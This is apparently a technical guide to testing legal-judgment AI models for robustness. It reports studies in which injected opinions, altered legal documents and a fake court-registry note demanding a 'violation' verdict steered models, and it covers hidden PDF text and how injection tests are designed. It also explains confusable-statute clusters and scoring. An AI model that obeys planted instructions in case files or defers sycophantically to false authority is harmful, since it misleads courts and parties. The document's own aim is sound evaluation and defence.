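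The pupil's opinion is more revealing than the judge's. A schoolchild's guess about a criminal charge carries next to no information, yet it lowers accuracy by between 6.6 and 25.6 points. Much of that must come simply from naming a wrong charge next to the question. The judge's status then costs a further 4.4 to 18.8 points. For Llama 3, the pupil's opinion alone accounts for 25.6 of the 30 points that it lost with the judge's. Farui, the most accurate of the five, was the one that a judge's status affected most. (The paper's list of inserted sentences appears to swap the judge's and the lawyer's. Accuracy was lower with the lawyer's opinion than with the pupil's for every model too, so the comparison survives.)

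Hu and colleagues conclude that the models are weak at logical reasoning. The pupil results support this better than the judge results do, because deferring to a judge can be sensible. Suppose a model gives the right charge, A, a probability of 67%, which is GPT-3.5's accuracy, and each of the other three 11%. Suppose it also assumes that judges choose correctly 90% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three. If a judge says the charge is B, the odds of A against B become

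*0.67 × 0.033 : 0.11 × 0.90 ≈ 0.022 : 0.099*

and B is now more than four times as likely as A. The model can't know that the judges in this test are always wrong. Its answer is still incorrect, since the charge depends on what the defendant did, but the mistake may come from deference and not from an inability to reason about law. To separate the two, a builder can add cases where the judge is right, or say in the prompt that nobody's opinion counts as evidence.

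The attack that adds statutory elements has a different weakness, because the added text comes at the end of the case facts and a model could reasonably read it as more facts. If the text says that the defendant acted on purpose and the original charge was one of negligence, the correct answer may have changed. Hu and colleagues intended the facts to stay the same and had legal experts prepare the material, but a lawyer would still need to read each finished case before anyone attributes Baichuan2's 24.3-point drop to model error.

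Some of these attacks can happen by accident. The reworded question lowered the models' scores by 9.1 to 19.8 points, and a prosecutor who asks an assistant "is this fraud or something else?" is unintentionally rewording the question in much the same way.

Hu and colleagues also inserted the opinions between different sentences of the prompt. The opinions reduced accuracy most at the beginning and end of the prompt and least in the middle. The remedies the researchers tried had mixed results. The statutory elements made Baichuan2 lose 31% of its accuracy, but only 3% with two example cases in the prompt. Adding the examples raised Farui's loss from 12% to 27%.

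### Authority and framing in later models

Irrelevant opinions can still change the verdicts of newer models. *AFL-Law* (2026) had models decide 100 Indian Supreme Court cases as a neutral judge, then decide them again with a legally irrelevant expert opinion favouring one side. The opinion changed 37% of Grok 4-3's verdicts and 33% of Llama 4's.

Presenting the case in a way that favoured one side had a much larger effect. It changed 71% of GPT-5.4's verdicts at the lower of two reasoning settings, 76% at the higher one, and all of Grok 4-20-R's verdicts. The difference between the two GPT-5.4 settings is only five cases in 100, which is too small to show that extra reasoning made the model worse, though there is no sign that it helped.

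Framing is hard to test fairly because a persuasive account of a dispute often leaves things out, and if it omits a material fact, the correct verdict may change. To use framing as an edit that should not change the verdict, a test builder has to list the material facts first and check that the reframed account includes all of them. This is harder in close cases, where the verdict may depend on how much weight the court gives each fact.

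In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested models with false law instead of opinions. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered without documents, then with the two real acts, and then with altered copies in which the dates, the scope or the links between provisions were wrong. The prompt allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

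| Model | No documents | Real documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered documents steered the better models to wrong answers. Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy towards citations and argue that larger models are more likely to rationalise a false authority.

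A less worrying explanation for the wrong answers is that the models read the altered documents carefully. If an altered regulation gives the wrong date of entry into force, a model that relies on it will get the question wrong. Llama-3.1 8B did best with the altered documents but worst with the real ones, so its apparent resistance may just be poor reading. The models that had answered correctly from memory had some grounds for rejecting the altered text, but laws change, so it is usually right to rely on the supplied document over memory.

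Molfetta and colleagues contrast law with medicine, where a model can check a claim against stable facts about the body. GPT-OSS 120B performed better in medicine than in law, scoring 54.8% with misleading medical text. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's medical score fell to 18.8%, almost as low as its score in law, so the contrast doesn't hold for every model.

Altering only part of a document makes a fairer test than altering all of it, because the model may be able to spot false passages that contradict the unaltered ones. GPT-OSS 20B scored 88.4% with the real documents and 35.7% when a fifth of the legal text was altered. This result is better evidence than the fully altered one that the model doesn't scrutinize its input enough, but only if someone checks that the partly altered documents do contain contradictions.

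### Obeying an instruction and changing a verdict

In the main experiment of *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models use the legal authority they name. They kept the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases fixed and changed the article in question, for example from Article 8, on private life, to Article 3, on torture. The models almost always named the article they had been given, but in cases where the correct answers for the two articles differed, five models changed their verdict only 21.4% to 53.3% of the time. Naming an authority is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on it. This also applies to fabricated authority, because a model that repeats the name of an invented ruling might have given the same answer without it.

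For the injection test they used 30 cases per model and added a fake note from the court's registry that told the model to find a violation. They report how often the model gave that verdict, and how often the verdict differed from the one it had given without the note:

| Model | Gave the demanded verdict | Changed its verdict | Changed, out of the cases where it could (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
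| Qwen3-8B | 86.2% | 41.4% | 12 of 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 27.6% | 8 of 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 30.0% | 9 of 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.4% | 18.5% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.7% | 20.0% | 6 of 10 |

The first two columns differ because the verdict requested in the note was always "violation". A model that had already found a violation counts as obedient if it repeats that answer. A model that answered "violation" to every case without reading anything would score 100% for obedience.

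The rate of changed verdicts has the opposite fault and can make a model look too safe. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict least often, but it had already found a violation in most cases, so the note had little left to change. The last column corrects for this. Let *o* be the share of cases in which the model gives the demanded verdict and *c* the share in which it changes to that verdict. The cases it could have changed are those it did change, *c*, plus those in which it held out, *1 − o*, so the share that gave way is

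*c / (c + 1 − o)*

For Llama-3.1-8B this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. The estimate assumes that every changed verdict went from "no violation" to "violation". There are too few cases to rank the models reliably, but the estimates range from 50% to about 83%, well above the published rates of change.

Sadhu and colleagues stress that every model obeyed the note more often than it changed its verdict when the article changed. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes verdicts that stayed the same and the second counts only changes. If we count only changed verdicts, the note had a larger effect than the change of article only for Qwen3-8B. They acknowledge this but base their main claim on obedience, which they consider more defensible. Obedience seems the less useful measure, because a model could score well on it without reading the note.

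Some verdicts would have changed without the injection. When Sadhu and colleagues only reworded the question, the models changed 13.8% to 23.3% of their verdicts. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the injection changed only about one more verdict in every 30 than rewording did.

### Design choices

The *target*, the answer the injection demands, should differ from the model's own answer. When there are many possible charges, a builder can run the clean cases first and choose a target that is neither the gold label nor the model's answer. A charge that lawyers might confuse with the right one, as in J&H, is a harder test than an absurd one. Choosing targets based on each model's answers gives the models slightly different injections, which makes their results less comparable.

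With only two verdicts, it is simpler to write a "guilty" and an "innocent" version of every injection and use both on every case. Every model then receives the same texts, and the builder can later select the injections that opposed the answer each model gave without an injection. Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting only cases that the model first answered correctly, so any wrong target also differs from the model's answer. Using both versions also shows whether an injection backfires, as it may have done with ChatGPT. If a demand for acquittal makes convictions more common, the injection is still affecting the model's verdicts.

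*Placement* needs to vary independently of the family. If every invented ruling is at the start of the prompt and every order at the end, position alone could explain a difference between the two. Given what Hu and colleagues found, a reasonable minimum would be to try each text at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of the case. Real filings offer more places to insert an injection. A note from TRT-7, a Brazilian labour court, lists attachments, comments, images and file metadata, and CIJMG adds captions, bibliographies and the last pages of long documents.

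*Visibility* is a property of the file that is often lost before the text reaches the model. Sagin explains that most AI systems extract the characters stored in a PDF and disregard their colour and size. After extraction, white text and black text look the same, so the model can't tell that the text was hidden. A system that reads an image of the page would miss the white text. Pasting an injection into a plain-text prompt therefore tests the model, while uploading a PDF tests the whole product, including its text extraction and any screening. Product builders should run both tests. If the model fails on plain text but the product passes with the PDF, the screening is blocking the injection, and an attacker who gets past it will reach a vulnerable model.

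The *control* serves the same purpose as the newspaper in the knife example. For a fake registry note, it could be a note about page numbering of the same length, in the same place and in a similar style. The pupil results suggest adding a second control that mentions the target charge without asserting it, such as a sentence saying that the court heard a fraud case the same morning. If that sentence changes as many answers as an order to convict of fraud, the model is reacting to the word rather than obeying the order.

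Each family also needs *several wordings*, because pasting one sentence into 500 cases tests only that sentence. Similarly, testing BERT with the knife phrase alone would have made it look better than it was. Different people should write the wordings, and the results should include the model's worst score across them as well as its average, since an attacker will use whichever wording works best. Keeping some wordings unpublished makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact texts. A fixed set still can't show the most an attacker could achieve by trying new wordings until one works.

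Courts and lawyers are starting to add warnings to their own prompts, so tests should run each injection with and without one. Sagin suggests telling the model to treat the document only as material to analyse. CIJMG suggests a warning that tells the model to report any injection and then draft a section fining the party responsible the maximum amount. Tests should also include these warnings in clean cases and in cases where a command is legitimate evidence, because a false alarm under CIJMG's warning would produce a draft penalty against someone who had done nothing wrong.

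## Building clusters of confusable statutes

The knife edit tests only whether a model can distinguish forcible seizure from robbery. A model can pass this test and still confuse forcible seizure with theft, or theft with fraud. A confusing-statute cluster groups similar offences like these, and the model must choose among them.

### Five ways to take a watch

Robbery (Article 263), theft (264), fraud (266), forcible seizure (267) and extortion (274) make a good first cluster. In every case below, a man obtains a watch worth 20,000 yuan from a woman. The value is high because every offence except robbery normally requires a large amount, and the thresholds differ. The five offences make ten pairs, and each pair needs its own condition.

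| Pair | What separates them | First offence | Second offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft / forcible seizure | Taking it unnoticed or snatching it openly | He takes it from her desk while she is out of the room | He snatches it out of her hand and runs |
| Theft / robbery | Whether he makes her unable to resist | He finds her asleep on a bench and takes it from her bag | He drugs her drink and takes it once she is asleep |
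| Theft / fraud | Whether a lie makes her give it up | He asks to see it and swaps it for a copy when she looks away | He says he is from the repair shop, and she lets him take it away |
| Theft / extortion | Whether a threat makes her give it up | He takes it from her locker | He threatens to post her private photos, so she leaves it in the locker for him |
| Forcible seizure / robbery | Force on the watch or on her | He pulls it from her hand | He knocks her down and takes it |
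| Forcible seizure / fraud | Whether she believes the lie | He says he is from the repair shop, she refuses, and he snatches it | He says the same, and she hands it over |
| Forcible seizure / extortion | Whether he takes it or she gives it up | He snatches it | He tells her to bring it tomorrow or he will post her photos, and she does |
| Robbery / fraud | Whether she yields to violence or to a lie | He says he will hit her unless she hands it over | He says the maker has recalled it, and she hands it over |
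| Robbery / extortion | Whether the threatened violence is immediate | He says he will beat her now unless she hands it over | He says he will beat her next week unless she brings it tomorrow |
| Fraud / extortion | Whether he offers help or makes the threat himself | He invents a blackmailer and says the watch will buy him off | He says he will post her photos himself unless she gives him the watch |

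Little of this is in the code. In China Daily's English text, Article 264 punishes whoever "steals" and Article 267 whoever "forcibly seizes", and neither defines its verb. Article 263 is slightly more detailed. It covers violence, coercion "or any other method", and the last of these includes drugging the victim. The remaining conditions come from legal doctrine, which is partly unsettled. Chinese scholars disagree, for example, about whether openly taking a thing without force is theft or forcible seizure. In the table, the thief acts unseen and the snatcher pulls the watch from the woman's hand, so that question doesn't arise.

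Articles outside a cluster can also apply to its cases. More specific fraud provisions take precedence over Article 266, so a false insurance claim belongs under Article 198. Bank cards are harder to classify because using another person's card without permission is credit card fraud under Article 196, but the last paragraph of that article makes it theft if the user stole the card first. Anyone building a cluster should either keep insurance, contracts and bank cards out of the fraud cases or add the relevant articles to the cluster.

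### Choosing the members

The simplest way to choose confusable statutes is to ask lawyers. An and colleagues took seven charges from a 1999 book on crimes that are hard to tell apart, and law graduates supplied the wrong choices in J&H. Lists like these contain real legal boundaries, and a lawyer can usually say where each one lies. However, they favour common crimes and record what confuses people. A model might also mix up two offences merely because their articles use similar words, which a lawyer would not do.

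Researchers who build prediction models have a different complaint, that expert knowledge doesn't scale. *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (2024) argues that methods relying on experts to define and label distinguishing features are hard to carry over to other civil-law systems. This matters less for a test, because a test may need only a few dozen clusters and its gold labels need a lawyer in any case.

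Another way to build a cluster is to start from the structure of the code, which groups offences by the interest they harm. The statutes in the watch cluster all come from a single chapter. But some similar offences are in different chapters, such as the two offences of taking bribes. Article 163, on company employees, is among the crimes against the market economy, while Article 385, on state functionaries, is in a later chapter on embezzlement and bribery.

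Cross-references between articles are a better guide to which statutes are confusable. When one article requires conviction or punishment under another, the drafters have marked a boundary between them. In China Daily's text, Article 163 refers cases involving employees who perform public duties in state-owned companies to Articles 385 and 386, and Article 196 refers card theft to Article 264. Following these references takes an afternoon and needs no model, but it misses boundaries that the drafters left unmarked, including the one between theft and fraud.

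Text similarity needs no lawyer at all. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguish Confusing Law Articles for Legal Judgment Prediction*, represented each article as a list of word weights, *t*, in which a word counts for more if it is frequent in that article and rare in the others. They then measured how similar two articles are by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

*s<sub>ij</sub> = (t<sub>i</sub> · t<sub>j</sub>) / (|t<sub>i</sub>| |t<sub>j</sub>|)*

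LADAN links every pair of articles, removes the links with weights below a threshold *τ*, and treats each group that remains connected as a cluster. The model first predicts which cluster a case belongs to, then extracts features that distinguish the articles in that cluster.

The method can join articles that have little in common. Suppose the threshold *τ* is 0.5, articles A and B have a similarity of 0.6, and so do B and C. All three end up in one cluster even if A and C have a similarity of only 0.1. Penalties can also distort the comparison. Theft, fraud, forcible seizure and extortion have nearly identical sentencing clauses, while robbery has a much heavier one, so comparing whole articles may place robbery too far from forcible seizure. The word weights reduce this effect because penalty phrases recur throughout the code and so get low weights, but removing the penalties before the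 comparison is safer.

Xu and colleagues also found a problem with the obvious method of deleting the text an article shares with its neighbour to show what is distinctive about it. This leaves mainly the status of the person who receives the bribe, both for the two articles on taking bribes and for the two on giving them. What is left of Article 385 (an official takes a bribe) is then almost the same as what is left of Article 389 (someone bribes an official), although the offences are opposites. An article's distinguishing feature depends on which neighbour it is compared with, so the watch table has a condition for each pair of offences rather than for each offence.

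The last source is the errors that models make. A builder runs a model on ordinary cases, counts how often it predicts article *j* when the answer is article *i*, and makes clusters from the most frequent mistakes. This finds confusions that no lawyer would think of, but it is unfair to the model that supplied the errors. Suppose two models each confuse 10 of 40 pairs of articles, and five of those pairs are the same. On a test made from the first model's 10 pairs, the first model confuses all 10 and the second only five, even though they are equally good across the 40 pairs.

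Some of the mistakes will also have happened by chance, so even the model that made them will score better on new cases, and a developer could mistake this for progress. Pooling the errors of several models that won't take the test removes most of the unfairness. Court records are another source, since they include cases where prosecutors charged one offence and the court convicted of another, which shows that trained lawyers differed over which statute fit real facts.

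I would let the automatic methods propose pairs and have a lawyer decide.

 If the lawyer can't write down the condition that separates two articles, the pair doesn't belong in the test.

### Cases where no article applies

Chen and colleagues divide their cases into two kinds. In a *positive case*, at least one article in the cluster applies. In a *negative case* none does, and the model should abstain. Let *G* be the set of articles in the cluster that really apply and *P* the set that the model picks. There are four outcomes to count:

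- *Exact choice*: the case is positive and *P = G*.
- *Omission*: the case is positive and *P* lacks a member of *G*.
- *Wrong neighbour*: the case is positive and *P* contains an article that is not in *G*.
- *False activation*: the case is negative, but *P* is not empty.

An omission and a wrong neighbour can occur in the same answer, as the fourth row shows:

| Case shown with the five property articles | Model picks | Outcome |
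|---|---|---|
| He takes the watch from her locker (theft) | 264 | Exact choice |
| The same | Nothing | Omission |
| The same | 264 and 267 | Wrong neighbour |
| The same | 267 | Omission and wrong neighbour |
| She asks him to look after the watch, and he keeps it and refuses to return it (Article 270) | 264 | False activation |
| The same | Nothing | Correct abstention |

Without negative cases, where no statute in the cluster applies, abstaining is always wrong, so the test favors models that always pick a statute. The negatives also have to be hard. A drunk driving case is too easy because any model can rule out theft, fraud and extortion. The case of the man who keeps the watch is better because he dishonestly keeps someone else's property, but his offense falls under an article outside the cluster.

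Other negatives should involve no crime, like the man who mistakes someone else's phone for his own. Real cases of this kind are scarce. An and colleagues searched the decisions not to prosecute on a Chinese prosecutors' website. Many of those cases had ended for reasons other than innocence, such as the suspect's death, so two law graduates read them one by one and found 462 in which the person was innocent.

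### What the cluster gives away

Showing the model a cluster makes the task easier than *open prediction*, in which it has to name the articles unaided and may fail to recall the right one from the several hundred in China's code. A cluster of two leaves four possible answers: either article, both or neither. Seven of the 11 clusters in Chen and colleagues' breakdown have only two members.

The cluster also gives the model a hint about which facts matter. Given Articles 163 and 385 together, a model can infer that the case depends on whether the defendant was a company employee or a state functionary. In open prediction, it would have to identify this distinction without the hint.

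A builder can learn more by running both the open prediction and cluster versions, in separate conversations. If a model names the wrong article in open prediction but picks the right one from the cluster, it probably can tell the articles apart but failed to recall the right one. If it is wrong both times, it more likely can't tell them apart. A high cluster score alone is weak evidence of how well an assistant will do when users type in the facts and ask what the crime is.

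### LexGuard's results

Chen and colleagues report these rates for positive cases, all with GPT-5.2 as the underlying model. The last column averages exact choices across clusters, weighting each cluster equally.

| System | Exact choice | Omission | Wrong neighbour | Average across clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexGuard | 88.71% | 9.68% | 1.61% | 79.17% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 58.57% | 39.39% | 6.39% | 59.47% |
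| With legal reasoning steps | 55.75% | 42.20% | 6.39% | 56.60% |
| With worked examples | 62.53% | 35.29% | 7.54% | 61.73% |

LexGuard leads GPT-5.2 by 30 points on exact choice and by 20 when each cluster counts equally. The reasoning steps given to GPT-5.2 were to check every article in the cluster against the facts and remove those whose elements were missing. These steps seem to have made it remove slightly too many articles, since omissions rose while it chose wrong neighbours as often as before.

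The paper gives percentages but not the number of cases. The next table shows the smallest total that fits all three rates for each system, inferred from those percentages. The errors fall into three groups because an inexact answer must leave something out, add something, or do both.

| System | Cases | Exact | Left an article out | Added a neighbour | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexGuard | 62 | 55 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
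| GPT-5.2 alone | 391 | 229 | 137 | 8 | 17 |
| With legal reasoning steps | 391 | 218 | 148 | 8 | 17 |
| With worked examples | 782 | 489 | 234 | 17 | 42 |

GPT-5.2 alone has 154 omissions and 25 wrong neighbours. In 137 of its 162 inexact answers, or 85%, it left out an article without choosing a wrong one. The test therefore mostly detected omissions, although some of these may come from uncertainty between neighbours. Nearly all of LexGuard's lead comes from leaving out fewer articles.

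The totals also suggest that the systems faced different sets of cases. LexGuard's rate can't come from 391 cases, because 346 correct answers would be 88.49% and 347 would be 88.75%. If its 62 cases were a sample of the 391, GPT-5.2 could have got all of them right, or none. Only a comparison on the same cases would show how large the lead is. Running LexGuard on all 391 would cost roughly $32, at an average of about eight cents a case by Chen and colleagues' figures.

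LexGuard's own figures are also inconsistent. A second table in the paper breaks down its results for the clusters where it made mistakes. Converted into counts, these are 42 evaluations, with 14 exact choices, 27 omissions and one wrong neighbour. The headline rates fit a run of 62 cases with six omissions, which is too few to include those 27. They also fit multiples of 62, and with 248 cases LexGuard would have made 28 errors, the same total as in the breakdown. But those errors would be 24 omissions and four wrong neighbours, not 27 and one. The two tables probably describe different runs, or one of them contains a mistake.

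Neither table reports the false activation rate. Chen and colleagues define the rate and refer readers to an appendix for it, but the cluster breakdown there omits it too. LexGuard may miss fewer articles because it distinguishes the boundaries between them better, or because it selects an article more readily. Its low rate of wrong neighbours favours the first explanation, and negative cases would test that explanation directly.

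Like the test, LexGuard groups similar statutes into clusters. Its agents then debate the articles within a cluster before its solver checks anything. When Chen and colleagues removed the debate, LexGuard's F1 score, which penalises both missed and surplus articles, fell from 78.96 to 67.47 for specific provisions on LeCaRDv2. A system may fairly use clusters, but if the test uses the same ones, LexGuard has an advantage over GPT-5.2 because it is built to make exactly those comparisons. Testing both on clusters that a lawyer chose without seeing LexGuard's would show how much of its lead remains.

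### Checking the article numbers

Several of the published clusters don't match their names. The table compares them with China Daily's English text of the code:

| Cluster name | Articles listed | What the articles cover |
|---|---|---|
| Drug storage | 363, 364 | Selling or spreading pornographic materials |
| Food/drug product | 140, 144, 197, 198 | Substandard products; toxic food; fraud with forged state securities; insurance fraud |
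| Traffic safety | 117, 120 | Sabotaging roads, railways and other transport facilities; terrorist organisations |
| Aviation | 121, 122 | Hijacking an aircraft; hijacking a ship or motor vehicle |
| Contract/financial fraud | 176, 192–194, 224–226, 266 | Mostly fraud, but 225 is illegal business operation and 226 is forced transactions |

The drug offences are in Articles 347 to 355, and most of the missing food and medicine offences are in Articles 141 to 143. The code has changed since that translation, as the title of LexisNexis' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)* indicates. But renumbering is an unlikely explanation, because amendments to this code keep the existing article numbers and give new articles a number with a suffix, such as 276a.

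Some of these clusters are sound apart from their names. Articles 363 and 364 are a good pair because only Article 363 requires a purpose of making profits. The two hijacking articles differ only in the kind of vehicle. Other clusters include articles that don't belong. Article 120 covers leading a terrorist organisation, which is easy to tell apart from damaging a bridge, so including it makes the traffic cluster easier without testing a fine legal distinction.

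Clustering can also separate similar statutes. In the breakdown, Article 385 is in a cluster with Articles 164 and 386, while Article 163 is in another with two offences against company property. A model shown either cluster never has to choose between 163 and 385, the pair Xu and colleagues use to explain what confusing articles are. Article 386 sets the punishment for the offence in Article 385, so an answer should include both rather than choose between them.

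How much the mismatches affect the scores depends on how Chen and colleagues made the cases. If they started from the article numbers, a wrong name affects the scores only if the model sees it. If they started from the names, a case about hidden drugs might have Article 363 as its gold label, and a model that rightly abstained would be marked as making an omission. LexGuard's low score on drug storage doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. LexGuard made no exact choices in the four drug-storage evaluations, which would fit cases made from the names, but it also made none in the four smuggling evaluations, where the articles and the name agree.

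Builders can prevent most of these faults by storing the text of each article next to its number and having a lawyer read the two together. A program can catch the simpler ones, such as the marriage and family cluster's Article "2601", which doesn't exist. It is probably Article 260a with its suffix run into the number, and a model that answered "260a" could be marked wrong because of the notation.

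## Running the test and scoring the answers

Even well-constructed test pairs can give misleading results if the model sees both versions at once or if the score measures the wrong thing. For example, a model could change its answer after 72% of the edits that should change it, yet get both versions right in only 55% of the pairs. A reader could mistake either figure for the model's sensitivity to the law.

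### Running the pairs

Each version of a case should go to the model in a new session. If one prompt contains the handbag case both with and without the knife, the model can find the edit by comparing the texts, but a lawyer asking about a real robbery has only one version. In Chen and colleagues' edited-fact test, the reasoning prompt asks for this comparison. The plain prompt has the same case input, so it probably contains both versions too. The scores then show how well GPT-5.2 judges a change that someone has pointed out, which is easier than noticing the decisive fact in a single text.

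For *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 250 cases, 138 of them legal, from a test of reasoning about legal and financial rules. They made two edited versions of each case, changing a fact that decides the case in one and a fact that doesn't in the other. The original and both edited versions used the same template and went to the model separately, and nothing in the prompt revealed which version it was.

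The other conditions should also match for both versions of a case. Wu and colleagues' answers from one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came through several hosting companies, so a base case and its edited version may have run on different systems. Sending the cases in random order helps because a model update halfway through then affects both versions about equally. Length limits also need checking. If the software cuts off a long judgment before the sentence with the knife, the model receives two identical texts and fails because it never received the edit.

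### Collecting the answers

The prompt should ask for an answer that a program can compare, such as one charge from a list or a set of article numbers. When a model answers in prose, someone has to extract the answer and can make mistakes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, let the models reason at length and then sent a second message asking which party should win. A tester who uses this method should read a sample of the long answers to check that the short ones agree with them.

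Some answers will be refusals, cut-off text or nothing at all, and leaving them out can change the ranking. LexGuard scores 78.0 on edits to amounts and 73.7 on edits to consequences, but it returned usable answers for only 14 of the 18 amount cases. If the four missing answers count as zero, the score for amounts falls to 60.7, well below the score for consequences.

If all 35 of LexGuard's missing answers count as zero, its overall score falls from 81.0 to about 71, slightly below GPT-5.2's 72.4 with the plain question, assuming GPT-5.2 answered every case. A refusal may do less harm than a wrong conviction, so a report should list missing answers separately. But the main scores should count them as wrong, as Wu and colleagues do, because otherwise a system can raise its score by skipping hard cases.

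### How often the answer moves by itself

Language models can answer the same question differently when asked again, even a minute later. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured this with 500 questions from US appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They asked each model every question 20 times with the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Claude 3.5 named each party as the winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

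Those models are old, and the questions were hard enough to divide the judges, so a simple phone theft should produce less variation. The percentages also overstate the problem for a paired test, because a single odd answer among 20 makes a question count as unstable. If *k* of *R* runs give one answer and the rest give the other, two runs chosen at random disagree with probability

*2k(R − k) / (R(R − 1))*

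For a split of 19 to 1 this is only 10%, but for 14 to 6 it is 44%.

Interpreting a paired test requires knowing the *noise floor*, the rate at which a model's answers change between runs of the same text. The simplest way to measure it is to run every base case twice. If rewording a case changes the answer 15% of the time and repeating it unchanged does so 6% of the time, the rewording accounts for only about nine percentage points.

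Without a noise floor, it is hard to interpret results on edits that should not change the answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, an irrelevant edit changed the answer, or left the tester without one, in 22.8% to 34.0% of cases, depending on the model. Two of their three configurations ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes some random variation likely, so it is unclear how much of the instability came from the edits.

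### The measures

For each pair, let *b* be 1 if the model gets the base case right and 0 if it doesn't. Let *e* be the same for the edited case, and let *m* be 1 if the two answers differ. With *n* pairs, and sums over all of them, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | *Σb / n* | Any |
| Accuracy after | *Σe / n* | Any |
| Raw change rate | *Σm / n* | Any |
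| Invariance | *1 − Σm / n* | Should-not-change |
| Pair accuracy | *Σbe / n* | Any |
| Correct-update rate | *Σbe / Σb* | Should-change |
| Attack success rate | *Σb(1 − e) / Σb* | Injection |
| Clean-correct retention | *Σbe / n* | Injection |

The last formula follows Chen and colleagues' definition, which makes retention the same as pair accuracy. The name suggests something else, the share of clean-correct cases that stay correct, and that would be 100% minus the attack success rate. A report should therefore print the formula next to the name. (The false-guilty rate used for guilty bias is 100% minus accuracy after, if every edit defeats the charge.)

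Comparing accuracy before and after an edit can hide changes in individual answers. If rewording 100 cases turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* found changes in both directions on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, after rewriting expert questions in the language of ordinary or distressed people. Some distressed versions improved the answer because they emphasised a useful detail.

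### One hundred should-change pairs

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs in which adding a weapon turns forcible seizure into robbery.

| Result | Pairs | Answer moved |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 55 |
| Only the base case right | 25 | 10 |
| Only the edited case right | 8 | 3 |
| Neither right | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 72 |

Accuracy is 80% before the edit and 63% after it. The raw change rate is 72% and pair accuracy is 55%. The correct-update rate is 55 out of 80, or about 69%.

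In 15 of the 25 pairs where the model got only the base case right, it gave the same answer to the edited case, so it either missed the weapon or didn't know that it mattered. In the other ten, it changed its answer to a wrong statute, such as extortion. In five of the eight pairs where it got only the edited case right, the model answered "robbery" to both cases, even though the base case had no weapon.

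Of the 72 answers that moved, 14 ended up wrong. The raw change rate counts them as successes anyway. Chen and colleagues' formula for what they call *change alignment* has this flaw:

*Align(f) = E[1{f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)}]*

Change alignment can mean the share of edited cases in which the answer changes, whether or not the new answer is right. The LexGuard paper's appendix instead defines it as the average score for matching the correct articles after an edit that should change the answer. LexGuard's published figure of 0.8353 probably uses the appendix's definition, which the paper applies to its results tables. If the figure were the raw change rate, it would not show how many answers had changed to the correct articles.

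The correct-update rate is a better measure, but its denominator differs between models because it includes only the cases each model first got right. In Wu and colleagues' test, MiniMax-M3 with thinking switched on updated correctly in 87.0% of its 146 such cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash in 86.9% of its 137. Because MiniMax-M3 started with more correct cases, it got both versions right in 50.8% of all cases, against 47.6% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

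Anyone comparing versions of one model can avoid the problem by choosing one set of pairs in advance. Wang and colleagues selected the pairs in which the original model gave a guilty verdict both times, then scored every modified version on those pairs. The denominator included the pairs that their method failed to repair.

### What pair accuracy adds

Pair accuracy is strict, but it may add little to the two separate accuracies. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested this on pairs of hate-speech examples and film reviews. If a model's errors on the two versions were independent, pair accuracy would equal the product of its accuracies on the two versions. Measured pair accuracy was always within 0.8 percentage points of that product. They recommend publishing the product next to pair accuracy, along with the correlation between errors on the two versions.

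This is partly arithmetic. One of their models got 95.5% of the original reviews right and 92.0% of the edited ones, so its pair accuracy had to be between 87.5% and 92.0% and couldn't differ much from the product, 87.9%. In the weapon example, by contrast, pair accuracy could have been anywhere from 43% to 63%.

Wu and colleagues' rule-based cases give a very different result. The last column here comes from their published rates:

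| Model | Original right | Decisive edit right | Product | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, thinking | 58.4% | 62.0% | 36.2% | 50.8% |
| MiniMax-M3, no thinking | 56.4% | 54.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 47.6% |

Pair accuracy exceeds the product by 12 to 16 points, so it adds information here. This is probably because some cases are much harder than others, and a model that can handle the rules in one version can usually handle them in the other. The product is still useful to report, but a gap above it may reflect a mix of easy and hard cases as well as careful reading of the edit.

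Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, compare pair accuracy with what chance would produce at the same overall accuracy. If a model gives *a* right answers across *n* pairs, and they fall at random, the expected number of pairs with both right is

*a(a − 1) / (2(2n − 1))*

The model in the weapon example has 143 right answers, so by chance it would have about 51 complete pairs. It has 55. Johnson and Marasović then calculate the probability that an equally accurate model would have no more complete pairs than this, which they call *relative consistency*. In one of their examples, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% pair accuracy has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while one with 75% accuracy and 55% pair accuracy has 37.1%. They acknowledge that the second model is still the better one to use. Relative consistency is more helpful for comparing training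 methods. It assumes that all cases are equally difficult.

### Scoring sets of articles

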